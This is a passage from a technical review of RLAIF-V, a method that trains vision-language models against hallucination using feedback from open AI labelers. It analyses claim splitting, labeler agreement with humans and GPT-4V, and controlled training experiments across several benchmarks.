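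Judging each fact separately, which is closest to what RLAIF-V does, was worse than judging whole sentences. It corrected 468 of the models' whole-sentence errors but introduced 644 new ones, a net loss of about one percentage point. Most sentences (63.6%) contained only one fact and so could not be split. If the whole loss came from the other sentences, it would be about 2.7 points on those.

Vethiappan and colleagues give two explanations. One is that a fact loses its context when it stands alone. A sentence from their test data says that two girls are handing out literature and balloons. If one girl had the literature and the other had the balloons, the sentence would be true, but the claim "Two girls are handing out balloons" would be false. RLAIF-V has this problem too. The other explanation is that one wrong verdict can decide the label for the whole sentence. This matters less for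 RLAIF-V, where a wrong verdict changes the score by one point.

The learned selection chooses among predictions rather than claims, with 12 predictions per sentence from two models, three approaches and two prompt styles. Vethiappan and colleagues left out the separate calls. They trained a small classifier, built from decision trees, on predictions for 47,203 labelled pairs, and held out a fifth of these pairs to choose the settings. The classifier's inputs are the predicted labels, their probabilities, how much the predictions agree, the number of facts and the length of the text, but not the image or the words themselves.

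Most of the method's gain seems to come from learning which predictions to trust, and splitting seems to add little. On the held-out pairs, the classifier reached 78.8% with four predictions based on whole sentences and 79.4% with four based on split sentences and the simple prompt. With all 12 predictions, it reached 80.1%. The method also needs tens of thousands of labelled examples, which RLAIF-V does not need.

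These results don't transfer directly to long answers. Fewer than 5% of the sentences had three or more facts, while an image description can easily have ten. When sentences were judged whole, accuracy fell from 77.4% for those with one fact to 63.7% for those with four or more, so there is more room for improvement in longer text. SNLI-VE also requires only one label per sentence, while RLAIF-V has to rank two answers that may both contain errors. Labeling both "contains an error" wouldn't rank them, but counting the errors in each still can. Splitting could therefore reduce accuracy on single labels and still improve rankings.

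The neutral cases are a greater concern for RLAIF-V. They were the hardest for every method, and the models identified only about 55% of them before the learned selection. RLAIF-V's labeler has no neutral label, so if a caption states that the man on the bench is waiting for his brother, the labeler has to answer "no" to indicate a lack of evidence.

One of the researchers also checked the splits of 100 short sentences by hand. Qwen2.5-32B added nothing in 98 cases and covered everything in 96. Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to RLAIF-V's splitter, added nothing in 95 cases but lost part of the meaning in 12, or about one in eight. Fine-tuning may have improved RLAIF-V's splitter, but it also has to handle much longer answers. Losing a false claim matters because a difference of one rejected claim is enough to create a preference pair.

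### Tests with text only

In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a text study, ChatGPT and human annotators each split 277 sentences into claims. ChatGPT produced more claims than the annotators for 48 sentences and fewer for 18. For the other 211, the numbers matched and the wording was very similar. Automatic splitters therefore seem more likely to split too finely than too coarsely, at least on single sentences.

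Splitting claims more finely does not reliably improve verdicts. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 when it checked atomic facts instead of whole claims, and mixed changes for smaller specialized checkers. Splitting also typically required two to four checks per claim, one for each fact. *MiniCheck* recommends against splitting until someone shows a clear gain in accuracy.

Results for claims about numbers conflict. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting improved macro-F1 (the average F1 across the possible verdicts) by 31.6%, though some errors came from splitting claims too finely or not enough. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting made verification worse, mainly because some of the yes/no sub-questions drew the model's reasoning away from the central fact. Its checkers sampled several lines of reasoning for each claim, and these already covered different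 aspects of the claim, so splitting added less.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) trace such conflicts partly to the evidence supplied with each claim. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the news passages relevant to each. Splitting helped significantly when the model received each sub-claim with its own passages. When all the evidence for the rumour was repeated after every sub-claim, splitting did not help and often made results worse, including on two other datasets.

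RLAIF-V resembles the unhelpful arrangement because its labeler gets the whole image with every question. The parallel is loose, since Akhter and colleagues put all the repeated articles into one long prompt, while RLAIF-V's labeler answers each question separately. Still, it may be worth trying a close-up of the relevant part of the image for each claim. Akhter and colleagues also found that wrong verdicts on sub-claims did much more damage than abstentions. RLAIF-V's counting rule doesn't allow abstentions, so the labeler either rejects a claim or lets it pass.

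The best size for a claim also depends on the checker. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, started from single facts that people had extracted from AI-written text. They merged these in pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on up to 16 facts per claim. They also split single facts further, into near-trivial statements such as that a book exists. They define a claim's atomicity as

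$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of facts}),$$

so a single fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four facts has atomicity 2. For each size, they measured the checker's confidence, the absolute difference between its probabilities for "true" and "false".

When checking claims against retrieved passages, Llama 3 8B was most confident on claims with one fact, an older Llama 7B on claims with two, and a 3-billion-parameter T5 model trained for fact-checking on claims with four. Confidence and accuracy correlated strongly (0.88) across datasets, claim sizes and checkers. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to decide when to split a claim further, using the gain in the checker's confidence as the reward.

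Training with that reward raised accuracy on claims from the search assistant Perplexity by an average of 0.12 over existing ways of splitting, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ChatGPT's claims, it raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. For ChatGPT claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, the trained splitter produced the highest confidence of the five methods (0.644) but the lowest accuracy (0.652, against 0.809 to 0.887 for the others). Lu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to a checker too weak for ChatGPT's more complex claims.

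They also cite earlier work in which splitting helped weak checkers more than strong ones. That fits the lack of change for GPT-4 and supports the use of splitting in RLAIF-V, whose labelers graded whole answers poorly. The benefit may therefore shrink as open models improve. The best claim size for LLaVA-NeXT 34B or OmniLMM 12B could differ from all three sizes that Lu and colleagues found. Developers could measure a labeler's confidence at each size from $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ alone, but the ChatGPT results show that they would need human labels to tell whether the more confident verdicts are correct.

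## How well open-model feedback agrees with people and with GPT-4V

A preference pair is useful only if the preferred answer is more truthful than the rejected one. In the 2025 version of RLAIF-V, people agreed with 96.7% of the pairs that LLaVA-NeXT 34B produced by checking claims, and with 92.3% of the pairs from GPT-4V's ratings. The figures are good evidence that checking claims works better than grading whole answers, but they don't reliably show that an open labeler matches GPT-4V, because the two models judged different answers, ties counted as agreement, and the sample was probably about 30 pairs.

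### The agreement figures

Human evaluators compared the two answers in each pair, and Yu and colleagues counted how often the evaluators considered the preferred answer at least as good as the rejected one.

| Source of the pairs | Agreement | Count if out of 30 | 95% interval for that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checks, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | 29 | 83–99% |
| Claim checks, OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | 27 | 74–97% |
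| Whole-response scores, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 66.7% | 20 | 49–81% |
| GPT-4V ratings (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | no whole number fits | – |

Yu and colleagues don't state how many pairs the evaluators read, so the last two columns are inferred. The smallest sample that can produce 96.7% is 30 pairs, which could also produce 90.0%, 66.7% and the 83.3% in another of their tables. Samples of 60 or 90 would fit too, and would narrow the intervals, but with a much larger sample, all four figures would be unlikely to be multiples of 1/30. The VLFeedback figure fits 13, 26 or 39 pairs, so that sample was probably a different size.

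Even with only 30 pairs, a gap as wide as the one between claim checks (29) and whole-response scores (20) would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The two open labelers differ by only two pairs, which is far too few to show that the larger one ranks answers better.

Counting ties as agreement raises all four figures. If people found the two answers equally good in a third of pairs, a labeler that chose by coin toss would agree with them on that third and on half of the rest. That makes 66.7%, the same figure as for whole-response scoring. Yu and colleagues do not report how many pairs were ties, so whole-response scoring may have been somewhat better than chance or no better.

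The labeler forms a pair only when it rejects more claims in one answer than in the other. If a careful reader calls the pair a tie, finding both answers equally truthful, the labeler has probably rejected a true claim or missed a false one, but the pair still goes into training.

### Why the comparison with GPT-4V is weak

VLFeedback's pairs mix answers from many models, and choosing between a strong model's answer and a weak model's is often easy. Both answers in an RLAIF-V pair come from the same model and may differ by a single claim. GPT-4V also rated helpfulness and ethical considerations, so an evaluator looking mainly for false details could disagree with its choice even if GPT-4V had read the image perfectly.

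Li and colleagues' checks of GPT-4V's ratings found less agreement with people than the 92.3% that RLAIF-V reports for the same dataset. Different pairs and evaluators may explain part of the gap, and accepting ties probably explains some of it too.

Neither version of RLAIF-V reports how often LLaVA-NeXT and GPT-4V agree when they check the same claims about the same images. Disagreement would not always mean the open model was wrong. Yu and colleagues chose text-only GPT-4 as the judge for RefoMB because GPT-4V kept misjudging which objects were present and how many there were.

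An annotator checked 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on each benchmark and agreed with 96 on RefoMB and 85 on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 has less information about the image. The annotator accepted or rejected verdicts that GPT-4 had already reached, which tends to produce more agreement than judging the answers blind. Still, these counts are easier to interpret than a percentage with no sample size.

### The same method at 70.0% and 96.7%

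Both versions of the paper compare ways to combine claim scores into a score for the whole answer and include a human check of the resulting pairs, but their figures are very different.

| Score for the answer | "Pairwise accuracy", 2024 version | "Agreement", 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rejected claims | 70.0% | 96.7% |
| Share of rejected claims | 58.0% | 83.3% |
| Average $p_{\text{yes}}$ | 69.0% | not included |

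The benchmark results printed beside the two scores that appear in both versions are identical, so the trained models seem to be the same, with only the human check changed. The two columns are different measures, so the 27-percentage-point rise between them does not show that the labeler improved, and nothing else suggests that it did.

In the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues do not define pairwise accuracy or explain how they handled ties. If ties counted as errors, the two figures for counting fit together well. The preferred answer would be better in 70.0% of pairs, equal in 26.7% and worse in 3.3%. For the rejected share, the split would be 58.0%, 25.3% and 16.7%, so about a quarter of pairs would be ties under either score. If the first measure left ties out instead, 89% of the pairs from counting would have to be ties, which is hard to believe.

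This reconciliation assumes that both measures describe similar pairs, though they can't come from exactly the same sample. The 2024 figures are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 pairs, and no count out of 100 gives 96.7% or 83.3%. Yu and colleagues most likely ran a second, smaller check with a more lenient definition. If so, 96.7% means that the labeler seldom prefers the worse answer, while 70.0% is closer to the share of pairs that give the policy correct information about how two answers differ.

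These checks give only modest support for choosing counting over the rejected share. With 100 pairs for each score, the 12-point gap in the 2024 version has a 95% interval from about −1 to 25 points. In the 2025 version, the gap is four pairs out of 30. Counting and the average of $p_{\text{yes}}$ differ by one pair in a hundred. The hallucination rates after training are a better reason to prefer counting.

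### Claims, pairs and rejections

People use "accuracy" for three properties of a labeler, and a labeler can do well on one and badly on another. Claim accuracy is the share of single claims that the labeler judges correctly. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has fewer false claims. Rejection precision is the share of rejected claims that are false.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 100 are false, and a labeler catches 70% of the false ones but also rejects 5% of the true ones.

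| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 true claims | 855 | 45 |
| 100 false claims | 30 | 70 |

The labeler's claim accuracy is 92.5%, with 925 of 1,000 verdicts right. Accepting every claim would give 90% accuracy but no preference pairs. The labeler's rejection precision is 61% (70 of 115), so nearly two in five of its rejections penalize a true statement.

To estimate pair accuracy, suppose each answer contains ten such claims and errors are independent. The labeler then rejects a different number of claims in each answer about 71% of the time. Among those pairs, the preferred answer has fewer false claims in 63%, the same number in 26%, and more in about a tenth. The same labeler therefore has a claim accuracy of 92.5%, a rejection precision of 61%, and a pair accuracy of 63% if ties count as errors or about 90% if they count as agreement.

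In this example, the labels are much more reliable when the gap between the two counts is wider. When the labeler rejects no claims in one answer and one in the other, the preferred answer is more truthful only 55% of the time. When it rejects none in one and three in the other, this rises to 87%. RLAIF-V picks its pairs at random from all those with unequal scores, so many of them probably have the smallest possible gap. Keeping only pairs with wider gaps would give more accurate labels, but it would leave fewer pairs and might strengthen the preference for short answers.

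In practice, the labeler's errors are not independent, which can help or hurt. Ten answers to one question repeat many of the same claims, and if the labeler wrongly rejects a claim that appears in both answers in a pair, the mistake cancels out. But if it regularly rejects a certain kind of true claim, such as a correct count of people in a crowd, the policy will learn to stop making such claims. More data would not fix that, because the labeler would repeat the error in the new pairs.

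Rejection precision also depends on how often the policy is wrong. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people label about 104,000 sentences, most of them from captions by vision-language models. The older ShareGPT captioner made errors in 26.6% of its sentences and GPT-5 in 6.5%. If the labeler in the example kept the same error rates on these sentences, its rejection precision would be 84% for ShareGPT and 49% for GPT-5. RLAIF-V uses the same labeler for all four rounds, so a growing share of its rejections may be wrong as training reduces the policy's errors.

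Low precision has been a problem in practice. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a text-only system in which a verifier checked each claim in the answers. In each of four set-ups, the verifier flagged between 141 and 157 claims, of which only 44.7% to 50.6% were true hallucinations. The others were verifier mistakes, differences between sources or mismatched guideline versions. Counting every flagged claim as a hallucination would have overstated the number detected by about a factor of two.

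### Audits of newer verifiers

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) checks explanations much as RLAIF-V checks answers. The goal is to help people who can't see an image, such as blind users, decide whether to trust a model's answer about it. OpenAI's GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes/no questions about visible details, then answers them from the image. The visual fidelity score is the share of questions answered "yes". GPT-4o is prompted to write questions for which "yes" confirms the detail, with "Is the person not wearing sunglasses?" given as an example to avoid.

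Three experts audited 210 of these questions, from 100 explanations, and considered 95.2% of them properly grounded in the explanation and the image. The verifier answered 95.0% of the questions the image could settle correctly. This figure measures accuracy on individual claims, and He and colleagues don't report it separately for "yes" and "no" answers. If 20 of 200 answers were "no" and all ten mistakes were among them, only half of the rejections would be right. The figure also excludes questions the image can't settle, which RLAIF-V's labeler still has to answer.

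Agreement was much weaker on whole explanations. Two experts judged 100 explanations, and He and colleagues compared their verdicts with the automatic score using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 between the two experts, but only 0.51 and 0.49 between each expert and the score. Part of the gap arose because the experts had to fail an explanation with even one wrong detail, while the automatic score passed any explanation with at least half its details confirmed. An explanation with one right detail and one wrong one would therefore fail with the experts but pass automatically, even if the program checked both details correctly.

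He and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o as the verifier with two small open models, Google's Gemma-3n-E4B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On average, explanations of correct answers had higher fidelity scores than explanations of wrong ones, by 0.109 with GPT-4o, 0.061 with Gemma and 0.154 with Qwen. Calibration error, which measures how far the score lies from the actual chance that the answer is correct, was 0.168 with GPT-4o, 0.197 with Gemma and 0.196 with Qwen.

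The test doesn't measure whether the verifier's answers are right, so this result doesn't show that Qwen is better than GPT-4o. An answer can be wrong even if the description of the image that comes with it is accurate, or right even if the description includes an invented detail. The reference answers are also unreliable. On VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, an expert reviewed 20 GPT-4o answers that had high fidelity scores but were marked wrong, and found that 12 were valid. The swap shows that small open verifiers give a usable signal about which answers to trust. Finding out whether they reject the right claims would take an audit like the one for GPT-4o.

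*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar overall figure from its own audit, but for a different task. The benchmark asks models about objects that are absent from a photograph but resemble something in it, such as a magazine when the picture shows a newspaper. Qwen3.5-Flash grades the replies, and a person who did not know its grades agreed with 95.5% of them in a sample of 200. Agreement was lowest, at 92.0%, on the benchmark's main task. The grader never receives the image. It reads the question and the reply and decides whether the reply matches the expected answer or rejects a false premise. The 95.5% agreement is therefore evidence that a model can read replies reliably, but it doesn't measure how well the model checks a claim against a picture.

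With GPT-5.4-mini as a second grader, the top-ranked model stayed the same, but Seed-2.0-Lite's overall score fell by 4.55 points. Seed-2.0-Lite often answered that the object was absent but then gave its position, and the two graders treated such replies differently.

### Open and proprietary models on the same questions

The replies are more informative about labelers than the audit is. Two PVFH-Bench tasks consist of questions such as "Is the magazine in the image?", the form that RLAIF-V's labeler receives. Wang and colleagues put them to ten models, five of which they also ran in a reasoning mode. Across these 15 configurations, the models answered correctly for 97.4% of objects that were present and for 77.8% of absent look-alikes. A labeler with these rates would seldom reject a true claim that an object is present, but would accept more than a fifth of false claims that a look-alike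 is present. The look-alikes are deliberately hard, so accuracy would probably be higher on ordinary hallucinations.

The three proprietary models averaged 80.6% on the look-alikes without reasoning, and the seven open ones averaged 74.1%. The best open model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, scored 82.2%, compared with 82.6% for the best proprietary one. The weakest, Gemma-3-4B, scored only 62.8%, although it recognized objects that were present about as well as the others did, so for this type of error the choice of open model matters more than whether the model is open. Reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-32B from 74.0% to 83.0% and the 8-billion-parameter version from 80.6% to 84.1%, but did little or nothing for the proprietary models.

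Questions that assume the object is present were much harder. When the question was whether the magazine was in the upper or lower half of the picture, the correct answer was that there was no magazine. On average, models gave such an answer or otherwise did not accept the false assumption in only 43.5% of cases, and reasoning made them worse. Claims about attributes and positions often contain the same kind of assumption. To reject the claim that the magazine is on the man's lap, the labeler has to recognize that the object is a newspaper. The labeler's error rate is likely to be lower than the models' error rate on these questions, because RLAIF-V's question allows it to answer "no", whereas the benchmark's question offers two wrong choices.

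*HalDec-Bench* covers more types of error, including wrong attributes, numbers, relations and text. Each model scored caption sentences from 0 to 100 for how well they matched the image. Saito and colleagues then computed the AUROC, the percentage chance that a correct sentence scores higher than an incorrect one. Guessing gives 50. The table shows some of the results for all types of error combined.

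| Checking model | Average over eight captioners | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-5's captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B (open) | 55.9 | 59.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (open) | 66.5 | 73.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 235B (open) | 68.8 | 81.9 | 57.6 |
| Llama 4 400B (open) | 72.1 | 81.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 75.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 85.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.8 | 85.2 | 75.8 |

Three of the four open models in the table beat GPT-4o on average, so a proprietary model is not necessarily the better checker. The strongest open model was still 5.8 points behind GPT-5 and 7.7 behind Gemini 3 Pro. All of them did worse on GPT-5's captions than on ShareGPT's, because stronger captioners make fewer and subtler mistakes.

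LLaVA-NeXT 72B, a larger model from the same family as RLAIF-V 7B's labeler, did little better than guessing. This is hard to reconcile with 96.7% agreement, but the tasks differ. The benchmark's sentences average 17.8 words and may contain several facts, while RLAIF-V's labeler gets one short question at a time. The benchmark also requires a number from 0 to 100, a less natural output for an older model than "yes" or "no". An earlier version of the work, *HalDec-Bench* (2025), reports that Gemma-3 did well on older tests with short, simple sentences and much worse on these longer ones. This is consistent with the case for splitting, although the older tests also contain artificial errors that may be easier to spot.

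A high AUROC doesn't guarantee accurate labels either, because it measures only whether correct sentences tend to rank above incorrect ones, without setting a cut-off. RLAIF-V's rejection rule does set one, and a model that ranks claims well can still say "yes" too readily. For example, Saito and colleagues found that the models tended to accept sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were correct.

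### How far to trust the human labels

All of these figures use human judgement as the correct answer, but people apply different standards. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three proprietary judges with two annotators, each of whom marked about 100 claims as supported or unsupported. GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with the other on 94.1%. It flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, which the paper attributes to the model being stricter about overstatement. The annotators labeled different samples, so the claims may also have differed in difficulty. Still, the gap of nearly 12 points for the same model is larger than the gap between LLaVA-NeXT and OmniLMM in RLAIF-V.

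The same audit reports agreement more usefully. Of the 46 claims that the second annotator considered unsupported, Gemini 3 Flash missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one. Gemini's five disagreements with that annotator were therefore all false alarms, so its rejection precision was 46 out of 51, or 90%. RLAIF-V's agreement column does not provide enough information to calculate rejection precision.

People also overlook errors. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), participants judged false claims about images. All of them rejected a toy gun that wasn't there, and 80% rejected a claim that the sky in a picture of a boat was cloudless. But most missed the more plausible errors. Only 40% rejected a claim that a baby's pacifier was a blue candy, and only 20% rejected the suggestion that the boat was made of wood. A labeler that made the same mistake about the boat would therefore agree with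 people more often than one that correctly rejected the claim.

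## Controlled experiments on the training feedback

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that training on the labels makes a model more truthful, so Yu and colleagues trained models on different versions of the feedback and compared the results. Models trained on claim checks hallucinated less than models trained on grades for whole answers, and pairs of the policy's own answers worked far better than pairs that included other models' answers. The reasons are less clear because most of the experiments changed more than one thing at once.

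Almost all of the experiments start from LLaVA 1.5 7B, a small model from 2023, and use two benchmarks, Object HalBench and the yes/no part of AMBER. Before training, LLaVA 1.5 7B names at least one absent object in 53.6% of its Object HalBench descriptions (54.5% in the 2025 version) and answers 73.5% of the AMBER questions correctly.

Yu and colleagues report one result per setting, without repeated training runs to show how much results vary by chance. Object HalBench has 300 test items in the RLHF-V implementation, according to *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025). With 300 answers per model, two rates near 50% have to differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and two rates between 10% and 20% by about 6. Rates also vary for other reasons; for example, OmniLMM's rate before any training is 12.2% in the 2024 version and 19.4% in the 2025 version.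 AMBER has thousands of questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a difference of much more than one point.

### Claim checks against whole-response scores

In the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues kept LLaVA 1.5 7B as the policy and had three labelers score its answers, first as whole responses and then claim by claim. The Object HalBench columns show response-level hallucination rates (lower is better).

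| Labeler | Object HalBench, whole responses | Object HalBench, claims | AMBER accuracy, whole responses | AMBER accuracy, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 48.4% | 39.5% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 46.7% | 33.0% | 57.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 58.4% | 20.6% | 74.5% | 80.5% |

Claim checks gave better results with every labeler on both benchmarks. The gap on Object HalBench is barely larger than chance for the smallest labeler but 38 points for the largest.

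The 34B labeler produced the worst Object HalBench result when it graded whole answers, slightly worse than no training. On AMBER, its whole-response scores gave the best result of the three, while those from the two smaller labelers lowered accuracy from 73.5% to little more than half. Yu and colleagues don't explain either pattern. In this table, a labeler's size is a poor predictor of how well it grades whole answers.

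With claim checks, the Object HalBench rate falls as the labeler gets larger, so Yu and colleagues conclude that the method benefits from larger labelers. But on AMBER accuracy, the 7B labeler did better than the 12B one. The three labelers also differ in their training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of general quality.

Yu and colleagues write that they replaced only the scoring step, but the two scoring methods differ in several ways. For whole responses, the labeler wrote a short justification and then a grade. For claims, a program read the labeler's probabilities of "yes" and "no". The whole-response method also used a second prompt to grade helpfulness from 0 to 3, while the claim method scored only truthfulness. A labeler that rewards detail may give higher scores to longer answers with more errors, which could explain the 34B labeler's poor result on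 descriptions. A cleaner test would ask the labeler whether everything in an answer is true of the image, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the whole answer.

Length may also explain part of the advantage, because counting rejected claims favors short answers. Only the 2025 version of the paper describes a length filter, but the claim-check results for the 12B and 34B labelers are identical in both versions, so the filter may not have applied to these models. However, 10.4% of object mentions were hallucinated with the 34B labeler's claim checks, compared with 28.3% with its whole-response scores, and this measure depends less on length. Shorter descriptions also can't explain the gain on AMBER.

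The 2025 version reports the whole-response result only for the 34B labeler and changes it from 58.4% to 53.1%. The new AMBER figures, 73.5% accuracy and an F1 of 77.7, match those of LLaVA 1.5 7B before training. Either the training left the yes/no answers almost unchanged, or the table has the untrained model's figures in the wrong row. In both versions, whole-response scoring with this labeler produced almost no improvement.

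### Training on GPT-4V's ratings

Yu and colleagues also trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on an equal amount of data from VLFeedback, the dataset of GPT-4V ratings. The model then hallucinated in 37.9% of its Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 20.6% after training on LLaVA-NeXT's claim checks. Its AMBER accuracy was 72.8% with VLFeedback and 80.5% with the claim checks.

Only the policy and the amount of data were the same. The instructions, the models that wrote the answers, the criteria and the labeler all differed, so the result compares two datasets rather than two labelers. Training on claim checks by LLaVA 1.5 7B led to a rate of 39.5%, about the same as training on GPT-4V's ratings, and to better AMBER accuracy, which suggests that the labeler was not the main factor. LLaVA 1.5 7B is very unlikely to judge images as well as GPT-4V, so its pairs probably had other advantages, such as containing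 the policy's own answers.

Cutting VLFeedback down to the size of a smaller dataset also removes one of its strengths, its large number of instructions. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) compares three datasets on a newer model, LLaVA 1.6 7B, and repeats the comparison with 5,000 examples from each. At that size, VLFeedback did about as well as POVID, whose rejected answers contain errors that GPT-4V inserted on purpose. POVID did worse than RLHF-V, which uses human corrections. VLFeedback is therefore a fairly weak baseline with little data.

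### Whose answers go into the pairs

To test deconfounded sampling, Yu and colleagues took the instructions from the RLHF-V dataset and trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on three sets of pairs. The first set contained the policy's own answers, labeled by LLaVA-NeXT. In the second, they replaced the preferred answers with the human-corrected answers from RLHF-V. The third was the original RLHF-V data.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Object HalBench | AMBER accuracy |
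|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | Policy's own | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Another model's, corrected by people | Policy's own | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| Another model's, corrected by people | The same model's, uncorrected | 28.5% | 76.4% |

Substituting human-corrected answers made the training less effective, even though they should contain fewer errors than the answers LLaVA 1.5 7B writes. Yu and colleagues suspect that the substitution introduced shallow patterns, such as differences in style between the two answers.

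That can't explain the result for the original RLHF-V data, where the two answers in a pair are nearly identical in style. Here the 2025 version points instead to differences between the errors LLaVA 1.5 7B makes and those made by the models behind the data. The evidence for these differences is weak, but the explanation is plausible.

This mismatch could also account for much of the second result, because those preferred answers came from other models too. But there is some evidence that style also matters. The last two sets differ only in their rejected answers. Using the policy's own answers as the rejected half should have reduced the mismatch, but AMBER accuracy was 3 points lower than with the original pairs, and the difference on Object HalBench could be due to chance. A style difference between the two halves could have cancelled out the benefit. Yu and colleagues did not try having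 people correct LLaVA 1.5 7B's own answers, which would help separate the two explanations by giving pairs with a matching style and relevant errors.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO: On-Policy Data Hold the Key* (2025) argues for using on-policy data, which are answers written by the model being trained.

The 10.1% in this experiment is also about half the 20.6% in the labeler experiment, although the policy, the labeler and the scoring method were the same. AMBER accuracy was almost identical in the two experiments. The instructions differed, and those from RLHF-V may be closer to the description requests in Object HalBench, which come from the same research group. Whatever the cause, a change that Yu and colleagues weren't studying had as much effect as some of those they were testing, so results from different experiments in the paper are hard to compare.

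### Counting, averaging and the rejected share

The comparison of the three scoring rules is the best-controlled experiment, because all three can use the same answers and claim scores. Yu and colleagues varied only how they combined the claim scores into a score for the answer.

| Score for the answer | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rejected claims | 13.3% | 41.8% | 79.9% | 85.9 |
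| Average $p_{\text{yes}}$ | 15.3% | 50.0% | 81.9% | 86.7 |
| Share of rejected claims | 27.1% | 53.4% | 78.1% | 84.9 |

On Object HalBench, counting rejected claims clearly works better than using the share of claims rejected. The percentage of object mentions that are hallucinated is also much lower with counting, at 7.5% compared with 13.9%, so shorter answers are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

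The choice between counting and averaging is much less clear. Counting is ahead by 2 points on Object HalBench, which could easily be chance. On MHumanEval, people found hallucinations in 61 of 146 answers with counting and 73 with averaging, which could also be chance. Averaging is ahead by 2 points on AMBER, which has so many questions that sampling error can't easily explain the difference.

Yu and colleagues chose counting for its results on the other two benchmarks. That is reasonable if the goal is better descriptions, since AMBER's questions require only "yes" or "no". But the 2025 version leaves out averaging, so its readers would not learn that averaging did better on AMBER.

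### Other models and other data

If pairs work only for the model that wrote them, developers have to generate a new dataset for every model. Yu and colleagues tested whether pairs also work for other models, using those from the first training round of RLAIF-V 12B, in which OmniLMM wrote the answers and checked the claims. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B and 13B, MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-V 2 on these pairs. Hallucination fell in these models on both Object HalBench and AMBER, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM.

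LLaVA 1.5 7B hallucinated far more often than OmniLMM to begin with, so it had more room to improve, and a larger drop doesn't mean that the pairs suited the other models better. Two of the four models come from OmniLMM's developers. Yu and colleagues did not train each of the four models on its own answers, so the experiment shows that borrowed pairs help but not how much is lost by borrowing them.

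The result narrows down the mismatch explanation. Like the RLHF-V data, OmniLMM's pairs did not come from LLaVA 1.5 7B, yet they helped. One difference is that OmniLMM and LLaVA 1.5 do well and badly on similar types of question in MMHal-Bench, with a correlation of 0.81, whereas the correlations for the two main models behind the RLHF-V data are close to zero. The benefit may depend on whether the models make the same errors, not on who wrote the answers.

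A newer experiment on a single shared error supports the same conclusion. *NOBODY Was There* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026) studied captions that mention a person when nobody is in the picture. Eight models wrote and judged pairs of captions, and the researchers trained those eight and 14 others on the pairs. The rate of such captions fell by 80% in the eight models and by 76% in the other 14. Every model made this error before training, so pairs from one model were relevant to all the others.

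Yu and colleagues also mixed RLAIF-V pairs with data from RLHF-V and from HA-DPO, a method that builds pairs by rule instead of asking a labeler. Both additions lowered hallucination further on Object HalBench. They take this as evidence that the sources complement each other. Without a control that adds the same number of extra RLAIF-V pairs instead, the improvement could simply come from having more data.

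### Later comparisons on newer models

Several later papers use the RLAIF-V dataset without testing the quality of its feedback. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) compares training objectives on a mix of part of the dataset and pairs built from TextVQA by the same method. *Reflective Preference Optimization* uses 4,000 examples and treats the preferred answers as a substitute for ground truth. This is a stronger assumption than RLAIF-V makes, because a preferred answer may still contain several errors.

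Two papers compare RLAIF-V with other datasets under matched training conditions. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, trained Qwen2-VL 7B with DPO on six datasets, including their own, IPA, in which the preferred answers agree with a reference answer. The table shows four of their nine tests. HallusionBench covers visual illusions and errors that come from language habits, POPE uses questions about whether objects are present, and MM-Vet tests general abilities with open-ended questions. Higher scores are better on all of them.

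| Training data | HallusionBench | POPE | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 86.2 | 3.6 | 63.1 |
| RLAIF-V | 50.2 | 86.5 | 3.4 | 58.2 |
| RLHF-V | 50.2 | 86.4 | 3.5 | 60.4 |
| VLFeedback | 52.2 | 84.7 | 3.6 | 60.6 |
| IPA | 54.3 | 87.2 | 3.7 | 64.2 |

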